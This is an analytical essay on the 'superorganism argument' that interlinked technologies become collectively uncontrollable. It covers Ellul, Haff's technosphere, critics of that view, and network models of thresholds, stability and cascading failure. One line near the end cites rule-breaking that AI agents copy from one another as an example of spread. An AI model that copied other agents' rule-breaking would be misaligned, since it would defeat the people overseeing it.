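# Interacting technologies and the loss of control: the superorganism argument

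## What the argument claims, and what "uncontrollable" can mean

According to the superorganism argument, technologies may form a system that nobody can stop or reverse once enough links join them, even if people can manage each one separately. For example, the residents of a city could switch off every car and lorry tonight, but they would run out of food if they kept them off, because those vehicles deliver it.

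In biology, a superorganism is a group, such as an ant colony, so integrated that its members cannot live or reproduce apart from it. Several writers have extended the term to humanity together with its technology. This extension is disputable, but the argument does not need most of it. It requires only that people depend on the system and cannot leave it, whether or not the system is alive, thinks or has purposes.

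A version of the traffic example appears in Cyborgology's *Technological Autonomy* (2012), an essay by the writer Doug Hill. He concedes that people can literally turn off any given machine, but argues that they have committed themselves to their machines so heavily that they could not survive without them, which puts turning them off practically out of reach. Besides cars, he cites Japan after the Fukushima reactor accident, where people wanted to be rid of nuclear power and their leaders warned that giving it up would invite economic disaster. The traffic example is stronger, because lorries do carry the food. The warning about the reactors was a prediction, which is much weaker evidence than a shutdown that somebody has actually tried.

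### The argument step by step

No single text sets out the whole argument. The version given here is pieced together from writing in the philosophy of technology, cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), geology, economics and research on the risks of AI. Few of those writers would agree with all of it.

1. People can manage each technology on its own: they can regulate it, replace it or switch it off at a bearable cost.
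2. Links between technologies make each of them depend on the others.
3. Beyond some density of links the whole sustains itself, and no actor can stop it at a bearable cost.
4. Nobody can undo the crossing of that line.
5. So managing technologies one by one does not keep the whole manageable.

The argument starts from the premise that each technology can be managed on its own. This distinguishes it from the more familiar fear that a single technology will escape control, such as an engineered virus or a machine that copies itself. If one technology was unmanageable from the start, its links to the others did not cause the loss of control, and the case falls outside this argument.

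The easiest of these claims to support is that technologies depend on each other. In his talk *Technium Unbound*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2014) describes how Thomas Thwaites tried to build an electric toaster from raw materials. Thwaites spent a year getting the copper ore, smelted it in his backyard and cast a plastic case. The finished toaster worked for thirty seconds and cost about two thousand dollars, while a shop would have sold him one for thirty. Kelly attributes the difference to the deep network of other technologies that supports every ordinary product. Even simple tools depend on each other. For example, a smith needs a hammer to make a saw, and someone needs a saw to cut the wood for the hammer.

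But we can depend on a network and still have a good deal of freedom to change what is in it. Francis Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, an attempt to model world society as a living system, gives the example of a company that needs a constant supply of news. The company does not care whether the news comes on paper or over a wire, and once e-mail is cheaper it stops using both printers and couriers. A society can depend completely on a function but hardly at all on the particular technology that performs it, so it can still replace that technology, a possibility the toaster story obscures.

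The argument depends mostly on the claim that beyond some density of links the whole sustains itself. This implies a threshold, a value of some quantity, such as links per part, at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly. One possible mechanism is falling friction. Heylighen writes in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* that a good shot at the first in a row of hard billiard balls may set a dozen in motion, but the chain will probably break after a single step if the balls are soft or the surface is rough. Cheap transport and communication have reduced friction in a similar way, so a poor harvest in one country now affects production in another, share prices in a third and employment in a fourth. Low friction is most dangerous where a process reinforces itself, as when buying on a stock exchange triggers more buying.

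This is a plausible account of why problems spread further than they used to, but it doesn't establish a threshold. On the billiard table, the chain lengthens gradually as friction falls, so an abrupt change would need further explanation. Heylighen also points out that low friction speeds up corrections as well as runaway processes. When prices respond faster to a shortage, so does production. He compares this to the appearance of blood circulation in animals, which let microbes travel faster before white blood cells made it safe. He expects world society to develop its own equivalents of white blood cells, provided it avoids catastrophe in the short term. More links could therefore reduce or increase control, depending on whether corrections keep pace with runaway processes.

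The claim that nobody can undo the crossing conflates two conditions, lock-in and hysteresis. Lock-in means that past investment and mutual dependence make a technology hard to leave even when a better one exists, though leaving can become easier. Hysteresis means that undoing the cause of a change does not undo the change, so a society could remove the technology and still not return to its old state.

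Finally, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Even if all four premises are true, they imply only that managing technologies one by one is not enough. People might still succeed by managing the links between technologies, or by acting together where each had failed alone.

### What it is to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the literature on AI loss of control never explains what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that applies well beyond AI. The goal can't be something that is certain to happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise by making it a goal. Success through luck doesn't count either, so a lottery winner didn't control the outcome even though she got what she wanted.

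This definition concerns what people manage to achieve, which can differ from what they command. A city council might have perfect command of the traffic and still be unable to both clear the streets and feed the residents in the same week. Chin and colleagues also conclude that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, because disruption is enough. This fits the superorganism argument well.

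In the superorganism argument, an actor must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The goals of its parts must not conflict too much. It must also have what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which means enough different responses to match the disturbances that threaten its goals. Dense links most obviously make this last condition harder to meet, because each link is another route for disturbances, and many small disturbances together can overwhelm an actor that could have handled any one of them.

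Control is always somebody's control over something. A shopkeeper can lose control of her deliveries while the city keeps control of its food supply. A sentence like "humanity has lost control of technology" therefore can't be checked until it is clear which actor has lost control and over what.

Some theorists would abandon the vocabulary of control. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss at length, hold that social systems reproduce themselves by their own logic and that outsiders can disturb them but never command them. If they are right, there was never any control for dense links to take away, which is a problem for the superorganism argument. The reply, which seems right, is that Watson and Brezovec's own advice to observe how a system works and shape the conditions around it comes very close to control in the broad sense. Without some such word, it is hard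 to state the difference between a government that usually gets the results it aims at and one that does not.

### Steering, stopping and reversing

Calling a system "uncontrollable" can mean at least three things. It can mean that people cannot steer the system by changing what it does, that they cannot stop it, or that they cannot reverse it by returning to the state before it existed. A city steers its traffic when it adds bus lanes or taxes diesel, and it would stop the traffic by keeping every vehicle off the road. Banning driving would not by itself reverse the arrival of the car, because the city would also have to restore shops and work within walking distance.

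Writers who call technology unstoppable often believe that people can steer it. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a 1993 book review, the roboticist Hans Moravec calls the global superorganism "essentially unstoppable" and adds in the same sentence that individual choices influence the details of its growth. These claims are compatible, and whether an unstoppable system should worry people depends on the outcome they want. If steering can reach that outcome, they control it by the definition above, even if they cannot stop the system.

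"Nobody can stop it" is ambiguous too. It may mean that no single actor can stop it. One driver who leaves the car at home makes no noticeable difference, and a firm or country that gives up a useful technology may lose ground to its rivals. Heylighen writes that individuals, groups and countries find it ever harder to stay out of the global economic and political system. This is a serious but ordinary collective action problem, of the kind people have invented laws and treaties to deal with.

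A much stronger claim is that the system would continue even if everyone agreed to stop it and acted on that agreement. The city's traffic is plainly not uncontrollable in this sense, since the streets would be empty by midnight if all the drivers agreed to stop driving. It is hard to think of any technology that would be, while it still needs people to fuel and repair it.

The traffic example does illustrate the claim that people could stop the system, but only with consequences they would find intolerable. This is probably the version most defenders of the argument have in mind. It is imprecise, because how bad the consequences are depends on who bears them and above all on how long people have to prepare. A city that had to do without lorries from tomorrow would face hunger, but if it had twenty years to build railways and freight depots, it would face a large bill. Showing that we could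 not stop the system tomorrow therefore does not show that we cannot stop it at all.

### Where the idea comes from

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the idea an influential modern form in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean all the rational and efficient methods in every field of human activity, including administration as well as machinery. He argued that techniques necessarily link up with one another, and that each success creates problems that call for more technique, until human intentions come second to the system. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) adopted Ellul's notion and used "autonomous technology" as a general label for the belief that technology is out of human control. He found that belief in a wide range of writers, including the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who wrote that technological advance "can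 never be stopped". Winner also reported objections and granted that they made sense. George Kateb dismissed the idea of machines with a will of their own. Seymour Melman, writing about the Pentagon, thought that people could be captives only of other people, and that talk of runaway weapons drew attention away from the officials who made the decisions. Kateb's objection does not apply to the version set out above, which gives machines no will, but Melman's does, because people who could stop a technology but prefer not to can excuse themselves by claiming that nobody can. Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with mail bombs, also thought technology virtually unstoppable. Moen (2019), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, argues that Kaczynski's case for destroying it rests on implausible ethical premises, under which the harms that technology prevents hardly count.

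Others have described much the same dependence and welcomed it. In *Metaman* (1993), Gregory Stock defined a superorganism as a community of organisms so fully tied together that it is a single living being, and he thought humanity and its machines had become one. He wrote that its long-term directions unfold largely beyond individual control, but he did not regard this as a loss, because he believed the superorganism shelters individuals and extends their powers. Publishers Weekly called the book "supremely optimistic". Moravec agreed with most of it but complained that Stock had overlooked the drawback of relying on a single system. Heylighen expects the global superorganism to bring more freedom and diversity. Kelly calls the web of technologies that require each other the "technium", a concept close to the geologist Peter Haff's "technosphere", and doubts that people will ever control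 it completely. He notes that there is no backup if it fails, but concludes that he is very optimistic.

This agreement between the fearful and the hopeful is some evidence that the dependence is real, but it gives less support to the stronger claim that the superorganism is real. Heylighen, one of the optimists, says that human society is probably closer to a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive on their own, than to an insect colony, and he treats the superorganism mainly as a useful way of looking at society. A 1995 paper listed in the annotated bibliography *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* concluded that humanity could not yet be seen as a superorganism and that serious obstacles stood in the way of further integration.

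### Brakes that are hard to see

In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in the magazine *Wired* that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were propelling humanity into the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He mainly feared technologies that copy themselves, so his argument is related to the one examined here, and the same reply applies to both. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) observed that Joy clearly saw the technology's momentum but saw no controls, which does not mean that there are none. They argued that someone who looks only at the technology will overlook the controls that exist in the surrounding society, in courts, governments, markets and protest movements.

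Their examples included nuclear power and genetically modified food. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household power from uranium, and as late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about a hundred. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but it soon met regulation in Europe, protests in India and wary customers in many places. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than a million dollars from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when traces turned up in other crops.

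Brown and Duguid are right about the inference, and their point refutes many confident statements about runaway technology. Their examples are limited, however. Nobody had come to depend on a household reactor, and modified crops were new when the resistance began, so society restrained both technologies before the links in the argument's premises had formed. The superorganism argument denies that society can do this afterwards, and only cases in which people already relied on the system can settle whether it can.

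Four questions make such cases comparable. The first is whether each part was manageable alone. If it was not, the trouble came from a dangerous component, and the links explain little. The second is whether the links produced an abrupt change. A slow worsening would still be bad, but it would leave time to react and would not support the claim about a threshold. The third is who tried to stop or reverse the system, and with what result. Melman's suspicion is useful here, because a system that no one has tried to stop has not been shown to be unstoppable. The fourth is what people gave up in the attempt and how long it took. Without both answers, we cannot tell whether the sacrifice was bearable.

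## The technosphere: the claim that the threshold has already been crossed

The fullest statement of the superorganism argument comes from Peter Haff, a physicist by training who held posts in Duke University's schools of engineering and the environment (Duke Today, *Duke Flags Lowered*, 2024). Haff thought the threshold had already been crossed. His handbook entry *Technosphere* (2023) describes large-scale technology as now "largely beyond human control" and calls its passage into that state a tipping point "the effects of which cannot now be undone".

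### What belongs to the technosphere

Haff defined the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts. His lists include power grids, farms and computers, but also schools, armies, governments, religious institutions, artworks and office memos. Galbraith, Faisal and colleagues (2025) use the word more narrowly in *Delineating the technosphere*, only for buildings, infrastructure, machinery and other things people have made. The difference matters for control because, on Haff's definition, any government that tries to restrain technology is itself part of the technosphere.

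Geologists divide the Earth into spheres of air, water, rock and living matter, and Haff proposed the technosphere as a fifth. The philosopher Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, lists the five properties that Haff found in the older spheres. These spheres extend over the whole globe, take material and energy from what was there before, leave the earlier spheres working, recycle what they use, and run without anyone directing them. Haff thought the technosphere had all five properties to some degree, though it recycles badly.

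Comparing the technosphere to the atmosphere makes a lack of control look normal, since nobody controls the atmosphere and this doesn't seem strange. But as Mendes points out, the technosphere contains people, who can notice how it works and change it, whereas nothing in the atmosphere can.

Energy is central to Haff's account because he thought of a system as a set of parts that use energy in organised behaviour. In 2013 he estimated that the technosphere consumed about 17 terawatts, or 17 trillion watts. World energy use is now closer to 19 or 20 terawatts, depending on how one counts electricity from wind, water and sun. The population has also grown, so energy use per person has hardly changed from roughly 2,400 watts, more than twenty times what a human body uses.

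### The rules

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, gave six rules for how people and large technical systems affect one another. (The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity reshapes the planet.) He borrowed from physics the practice of choosing a level of detail. For example, someone studying regional traffic needs only the density of cars on the road and can ignore individual cars. For any person or other system, Haff sorted the world into things that are much smaller, about the same size or much larger, and asked which could act on which.

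1. Inaccessibility: large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in them. An insurance company that cancels a policy reaches its customer only through something of her own size, such as a letter.
2. Impotence: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. A bureaucracy seldom changes a policy because one person complains.
3. Control: a person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he has himself. A captain can command a warship only because its designers simplified it until one person could handle it, and nobody did this for the technosphere.
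4. Reciprocity: people can interact directly only with systems of about their own size. They can drive a car, but they have no such hold on a single transistor or on the transport network.
5. Performance: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere going, for example by holding a job and paying taxes.
6. Provision: most people must get from the technosphere the conditions they need to survive and function. In the same way, a railway has to keep its tracks smooth and its wheel bearings greased if its carriages are to run.

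Some of these rules are close to common sense, and Haff noted that the fourth follows from the first two. He also allowed exceptions to the rule of impotence. Leaders can have large effects, including leaders who oppose the system they live in, such as Gandhi and Mandela, and a small failure can spread when parts depend tightly on one another. The argument depends mainly on the rule of control.

Haff's later rules apply to every system, and Haff (2018), in *3.3 Regulative and constitutive rules*, includes mobile phones, universities and military alliances. By 2023 he had added a rule of agency, under which every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival. The rule of performance became the rule that a system's parts act to support this purpose. The rule of provision changed more. In 2014 it concerned what people need from the technosphere, but in the later version a system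 acts to keep its parts performing by enabling, rewarding or compelling them. A 2018 blog post, *3.4 The Rule of Performance*, compares a student, as a tiny component of the technosphere, to a red blood cell, which helps to keep the whole body alive by bringing oxygen to a kidney.

Haff added that a purpose in this sense requires neither consciousness nor intention, so it is hard to see what the word adds. A candle flame draws up wax and burns it, which melts more wax, and this continues as long as there is wax and air. We could say that the flame has the purpose of surviving, but we would learn only that it persists. Haff had already explained persistence without purpose in a 2014 paper, because a system that did not reliably find energy would have run down and we would not be here to observe it.

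Attributing a purpose to the technosphere would be useful if it found new ways to keep going whenever somebody blocked the old ones. Something similar does happen when a government decides to close its coal mines, because the owners lobby and the miners strike, but their own purposes explain this resistance well enough. The case for attributing a purpose to an ant colony is stronger, because natural selection favoured colonies whose members kept them going. There is only one technosphere, so it has not been selected over rivals in this way.

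### From a system nobody understands to a system nobody controls

In the 2023 entry, Haff also gives the reasoning behind his conclusion that the technosphere is effectively autonomous. Nobody designed it, and it has kept running for years across the whole globe although people do not understand its underlying dynamics. To Haff, this suggests that it has more modes of behaviour than its would-be controllers know about or can regulate.

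The argument that the technosphere is autonomous because it has too many modes of behaviour to control relies on Ashby's principle of requisite variety. In Haff's numerical version, a controller needs at least N effective responses to counter N different disturbances.

Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a hall at exactly 18 degrees. Unheated, the hall is at the outside temperature, which may be 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 15 degrees. A heater with six settings, which add 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 degrees, can always bring it to 18. If the heater can add only 3 or 6 degrees, the caretaker can at best reduce the six possible temperatures to three (6, 12 and 18), and reaches the target only when it is 12 or 15 degrees outside. In simple cases like this one, where a response never produces the same result for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes must be at least the number of disturbances divided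 by the number of responses.

But the number of responses the caretaker needs depends on what she wants. If she accepts any temperature of 6 degrees or more, the single setting that adds 6 degrees is enough in any weather. If she wants the heater off, she needs one switch.

The same is true of the technosphere. Keeping eight billion people fed is a demanding goal, because a failed harvest, a port strike, a crop disease and a fuel shortage each call for a different response. Switching the technosphere off is a coarse goal, and a few blunt measures, such as cutting fuel supplies, would achieve much of it. The authorities would still need ways to deal with the people who would hoard fuel and restart their generators, but Ashby's principle does not rule out a shutdown. People probably can't reach both goals together at present. Haff's appeal to requisite variety therefore supports the claim that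 stopping the system would do too much harm, which the city without lorries also illustrated, but not the stronger claim that people could not stop it at all.

The inference has two other weak points. First, Haff moved from the number of disturbances that threaten a goal to the number of behaviours that a system has, and the two numbers can be very different. A car engine can be in an astronomical number of physical states, but a driver needs only a few pedals because hardly any of those differences affect where the car goes. Second, people can sometimes control what they don't understand. Eighteenth-century doctors inoculated patients against smallpox without knowing what a virus was. The technosphere runs without anyone understanding it, which shows that its survival does not require our understanding but leaves open whether steering it does.

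Haff meant something weaker by "autonomous" than the word suggests. In 2014 he wrote that it means only that the technosphere will tend to resist attempts to impair its function, not that people cannot influence it. In 2023 he proposed a short-run compromise: people would accept rising energy use, and in return more of the energy would go to sectors such as medicine or capturing carbon from the air. Arranging such a compromise would itself be a way of steering the technosphere.

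### Who counts as a controller

As Haff worded it, the rule of control compares a technological system with one human being, who unsurprisingly has fewer possible responses. We can infer little from this about what people can do together. A country's food supply, for example, depends on farmers, hauliers, shopkeepers and inspectors who each respond to problems the others never hear about, and together they have far more responses than any minister. Their responses do not always give them control, because they may work against one another.

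Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017) develop this objection at length in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*. They agree with Haff that technology constrains people heavily. For instance, investors in fossil fuels want to recover their money, which slows the move to renewable energy. But they call his position extreme, because he infers from the weakness of individuals that people are also weak collectively. They place governments, bureaucracies and other institutions between the individual and the large technical system. These institutions, they argue, have macro-agency, a collective capability to govern and transform technology that arises from the actions of many connected people. Citizens can, for example, vote for a government that will close a power station, which none of them could do alone.

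Their examples are the global ban on CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and Germany's exit from nuclear power, which was under way when they wrote and finished in 2023. They think Haff's most fundamental mistake is to ignore people's capacity to reflect on their situation and act differently. They add that theories about society can change it, sometimes in ways that make the theories true. This could apply to Haff's theory, since people who believe that nobody can control technology have little reason to try.

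Donges and colleagues also object that Haff's view would make the United Nations' sustainable development goals futile. That is a reason to hope he was wrong, not evidence that he was. Haff replied in 2023, citing their paper. He wrote that attention to physical necessity, from a detached perspective, identifies the limits on which goals people can achieve. This is a fair answer to the objection about the goals, but it does not address the examples. He could have said that other chemicals and power stations replaced the old ones while the technosphere as a whole kept growing. That would have been a good reply and would have preserved the claim that nobody can stop the whole, but it would also have conceded that governments can steer the whole by removing parts of it.

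Haff's definition also allows a much less satisfactory reply. Since governments belong to the technosphere, he can describe whatever they achieve as something the technosphere did to itself. He came close to this in 2014, when he suggested that stresses from climate change might bring about a system-wide response, which could be a first step towards "self-limiting" behaviour in the technosphere. If a successful climate policy would count as the technosphere limiting itself, it is hard to think of any success that would count against its autonomy. The claim then cannot be refuted, but only because it no longer implies much about what people can do.

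*Does the technosphere exist?* (2025), a blog post whose author calls the impression of human control "a pre-scientific delusion", has the same difficulty. The post argues that the technosphere is creative, as the biosphere is, and that it produces entirely new phenomena such as lasers. Lasers are new, but people invented them on purpose. With the narrower definition that Galbraith and colleagues use, we can at least ask whether buildings and machines operate independently of governments. Most of them don't, since a pipeline that nobody maintains will eventually stop working.

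The historian of science Jürgen Renn takes a middle position in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere*. He accepts that the technosphere organises itself and that most people find it hard to influence large systems. But he warns against "subject swapping", which means treating some larger power, such as Fate or Nature, as an agent on which people can then rely. He has proposed the name "ergosphere", from the Greek word for work, to emphasise that human labour transforms both the planet and humanity itself. He thinks people can still shape this sphere if they understand it better. He also observes that a self-organising system may still break down.

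Haff would have agreed about the breakdown. He described a "Fundamental Dilemma of the Anthropocene", in which human well-being requires ever more energy but no system can increase its energy use forever. Growing energy use also brings unwanted side effects, such as new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate change. If these come faster and faster, people will eventually be unable to adjust in time to do the work that keeps the technosphere running, and it will fall apart, even though nobody can stop it on purpose.

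This possibility worries Mendes most. He accepts that the technosphere is becoming more autonomous, but insists that people made it unsustainable and that only they can solve the problem, by using fewer resources and recycling more. These claims are hard to reconcile if the technosphere is as autonomous as Haff believed, because people may then be unable to do what Mendes asks, even if nobody else can. His position makes better sense if autonomy comes in degrees and people still have enough influence to change how the system uses resources. In that case, he is much closer to Donges and colleagues than to Haff.

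### A tipping point without a date

Haff's argument that humanity cannot give up technology rests largely on an estimate of how many people depend on it. He reasoned that the world held perhaps ten million people before technology and now holds several billion, so on the order of 999 in every thousand owe their existence to technological systems. Without those systems, he argued, the population would shrink back towards ten million. One of his examples is the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser and provides about 40 per cent of the protein people eat.

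People do depend on technology, but ten million is a Stone Age population, so the figure describes what might happen if people lost farming along with everything else. In 1800, the world supported about a billion people without the Haber-Bosch process or an electricity grid. The harm would therefore depend on which technologies people gave up, though even a return to the conditions of 1800 would be the worst disaster in history. Like the warning about Japan's reactors, the estimate is an untested prediction.

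The estimate also matters for Mendes's argument that an unsustainable technosphere is an existential risk. He takes the term from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who apply it to events that threaten to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. A collapse on Haff's scale would leave ten million people alive, so it would meet this definition only if the survivors could never rebuild or if something else killed them. Mendes does not show that either would happen. He also gives no probability, although he lists it as one of three things that determine a risk's severity.

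At most, then, the population estimate establishes lock-in. "Cannot now be undone" is a stronger claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Haff's own view of prediction. Haff (2018), in *3.2 Technosphere Now*, argues that no equation can describe how the technosphere will develop, because nobody can list in advance the states it might occupy. Beyond short periods, he thinks its behaviour is unpredictable, even statistically. But then nobody can be sure that those states do not include a more manageable technosphere. Haff could reasonably answer that some general constraints, such as conservation of energy, hold whatever happens. He would still need to identify the constraint that rules out regaining control, and his rules do not contain one. The rule of control comes nearest, but his own example of the warship shows that designers can bring a complicated machine within one person's control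 by simplifying it.

It is also unclear when the tipping point is supposed to have occurred. In 2014 Haff wrote that the technosphere escaped human control through a "spontaneous crystallization" of previously separate technologies into a global network, but he gave no date. Mendes describes a process that began with the Industrial Revolution, sped up after the Second World War and was complete around the turn of the twenty-first century. This is more like two hundred years of growing dependence than an abrupt change. Haff's account of population growth, which runs from prehistory through ancient Rome and medieval Europe to the present, is even more gradual.

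Gradual growth in dependence can carry people past a line. Giving up modern technology may have become unbearably hard at some date, even though dependence on it grew only a little that year. But such a line marks the limit of what people are willing to bear, not a change in how the system itself behaves. It would move if people became more willing or better prepared.

Haff described a feedback loop that could in principle produce an abrupt change. People want new devices and services, and the work they do to get them supports further production, which creates more things to want. The spread of smartphones, for example, created a market for apps. Such a loop can produce a sudden jump, but it can also produce steady exponential growth, in which no year differs in kind from the one before. The word "crystallization" suggests a jump, since water freezes abruptly as it cools. But anyone can measure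 water's freezing point with a thermometer, whereas Haff named no quantity for the technosphere that corresponds to temperature, and no value at which control was lost.

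## What network mathematics says about thresholds

In network models, a node can be a power station, a firm or an animal species, and a link joins two nodes when one affects the other. Several quantities in these models could play the role that temperature plays when water freezes. Each has a calculable threshold at which the system's behaviour changes. The quantities measure different things, and people lose something different when a system crosses each threshold.

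### Connection

Suppose a thousand villages have no roads, and the government starts building roads between random pairs of them. Let c be the average number of roads per village. Each road connects two villages, so c reaches 1 after 500 roads. While c is below 1, a traveller from almost any village can reach only a handful of others. Once c passes 1, a single connected group contains a sizeable share of all the villages. Mathematicians call this group the giant component.

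Its share of the villages, S, follows from a short argument. A village has on average cS neighbours inside the giant component, and it lies outside only if it has none. When links are random and the network is large, the chance of having none is exp(−cS), so

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

If c is 0.9, the only solution is S = 0. If c is 1.1, there is a second solution at about 0.18, and if c is 2, it is at about 0.80. Raising c from 0.9 to 2 takes less than one extra road per village, but it changes the country from small, separate groups of villages to one where about four villages in five can reach each other.

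Above the threshold, the villages lose containment, because a cattle disease that could otherwise reach only the few villages nearby may cross the country. So can a vet who treats it.

The superorganism argument needs a stronger threshold than this one, because here the change is gradual and reversible and the critical value is very low. The giant component grows from zero, and at c = 1.01 it still holds only about 2 per cent of the villages. If the government closes roads, S shrinks along the same curve by which it grew. A smith who buys iron from one person and charcoal from another already has more than one link, so if people lose control of technology at this threshold, they probably lost it in antiquity.

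### Stability

A connected network may still settle down by itself after a disturbance. Many ecologists used to think that richer webs of species do this better than simple ones. In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, Thorne (2026) recounts how computer simulations cast doubt on this in 1970. Gardner ran them with Ashby, who had formulated the principle of requisite variety. Two years later, the ecologist Robert May expressed this doubt as a formula.

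May imagined n parts, each of which would return to its normal level at a rate of 1 if the others left it alone. Each part affects any other with probability C, so about nC parts push on it. The pushes are random, average zero and have a typical size σ. Because some push up and others down, they partly cancel, as the steps of a drunkard's walk do, and together they amount to σ√(nC) instead of σnC. The system recovers from small disturbances if the pull back to normal is stronger than the combined push:

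σ√(nC) < 1

If σ is 0.3 and C is 0.1, the left side is 0.95 with 100 parts, and the system is stable. With 120 parts it is 1.04 and the system is unstable, although no interaction has become stronger. The threshold is at about 111 parts. This closely resembles the superorganism argument, because each part is stable alone and the instability comes entirely from the links.

Real networks, unlike May's, are not random. May drew each effect independently, so the effect of foxes on rabbits had no bearing on the effect of rabbits on foxes. But these effects have opposite signs, because more rabbits feed more foxes and more foxes eat more rabbits. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability Criteria for Complex Ecosystems*, calculated that if every pair of effects has opposite signs, the limit rises from 1 to about 2.75. If the two parts in each pair either compete or help each other, it falls to about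 0.61. With the same σ and C as before, a predator-prey network stays stable up to about 840 parts, while a network that mixes competition and mutual help stays stable only up to 41.

Technologies include both kinds of pair. A heater and a thermostat behave like rabbits and foxes, since heat makes the thermostat turn the heater down. Power stations and computer factories help each other. If all the links in a network are mutually helpful, the pushes have the same sign and don't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to the number of links instead of its square root. Allesina and Tang's formula then gives a limit of about 42 parts. This result is the most favourable to the superorganism argument, which is mainly about technologies that need each other. But instability in such a network can mean either that all the parts grow together or that they all fail together.

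Thorne reaches a similar conclusion without random numbers. He divides each pair of effects into an equal and opposite exchange and the remaining imbalance. Under his simplest condition, the system is certain to be stable if the imbalance across the whole network stays below the weakest self-correction of any part, however strong the exchanges are. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a system is stable, though Thorne accepts that such guarantees typically fail as an unstructured system grows.

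Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016), in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*, tested May's prediction on 116 real food webs with between 6 and 54 species each. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the density of links or the spread of their strengths. When the researchers reshuffled the data to remove the unusually large number of weak interactions, more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted. Removing the correlation between predators' and prey's effects on each other produced a fainter version of the same pattern. The researchers had no data on how strongly each species limits itself, which might have changed the results. Their finding about weak interactions conflicts with Allesina and Tang, who had calculated that such interactions make predator–prey webs less stable. Jacquet and colleagues suspect that the effect was so strong because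 their webs were small.

May's conclusion may not hold even for all random systems. *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024) reports that some become more stable as they grow and their interactions strengthen. May himself did not think that large ecosystems were doomed. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) quotes his advice to look for the "devious strategies of nature" that keep them going, and *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023) describes his result as valuable because it prompts that search. The formula is a baseline from which an engineer can infer that a large system needs some stabilising structure, which will not arise by chance.

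A system that crosses May's threshold loses the ability to recover without help, which is different from being out of control. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), a review by Yang-Yu Liu and Albert-László Barabási, gives the example of a stick balanced on a hand. The stick is unstable because it falls over when left alone, but most people can keep it upright with a little practice. An unstable technology needs somebody to watch it all the time, which is a burden, but people lose control of it only if nobody can react fast enough or in enough ways.

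### Collapse

A link can also mean that one node stops working when another does. Power stations need computers to control them, for example, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way.

A single network is fairly robust. Suppose each node has k links on average and an accident destroys nodes at random, leaving a share p. Each surviving node then keeps about pk links, so by the rule for villages, a giant component exists only while pk is above 1. A network with an average of four links per node therefore fragments only after losing 75 per cent of its nodes.

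In the two-network model, a node works only if it belongs to the giant component of its own network and its partner belongs to the giant component of the other. The failures go back and forth. Some power stations fail, their computers go dark, and this cuts other computers off from the rest, so their power stations fail too. Let P be the share of nodes that still work at the end. For one network and for two, the equations are

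One network: P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]

Two networks: P = p[1 − exp(−kP)]²

The bracket is squared because a node must have a connection in both networks, and the square changes how the system fails. When P is small, the bracket is roughly kP. With one network, the right side then shrinks in proportion to P, so a small working cluster is possible. With two, it shrinks as the square of P, which is much faster, so no small cluster can sustain itself and the working part is either large or absent.

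With four links per node, about 37 per cent of all nodes in the pair of networks still work after the accident destroys 38 per cent. If it destroys 39 per cent, the pair collapses and no nodes work, whereas a single network with the same damage would keep 54 per cent of its nodes connected. The villages did not show this kind of sudden collapse.

The model makes harsh assumptions. Every node depends on exactly one other, has no backup and never gets repaired. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) also covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. Real blackouts are a further test of whether the jump matters outside the mathematics.

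Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few nodes with very many links helps a single network survive random failures but makes two interdependent networks more fragile, because a well-connected node in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other. An engineer who improves each network separately could therefore weaken the pair. This supports the superorganism argument's conclusion that managing technologies one by one does not keep the whole manageable.

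The threshold result doesn't support the claim that nobody can stop the whole system. A system that fails completely after losing 39 per cent of its nodes is much easier to stop than one that survives until it has lost 75 per cent. But people lose the ability to shut down a large part and keep the rest. For anyone who depends on the system, this may be the more serious loss, and it helps to explain why a shutdown would do so much harm.

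Adding links can also make the pair more robust. If each node has eight links within its own network instead of four, the pair survives until the accident has destroyed 69 per cent. Links within a network give a node alternative routes, while dependence on the other network gives it another way to fail. The phrase "density of links" covers both, so a density threshold means little unless we know which kind of link it refers to.

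### Spread

Some things pass from node to node without destroying them, such as diseases, rumours, panic selling or rule-breaking that AI agents copy from one another. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes. If R is 0.5, a hundred cases lead to fifty more, then twenty-five, and so on. Starting from a single case, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

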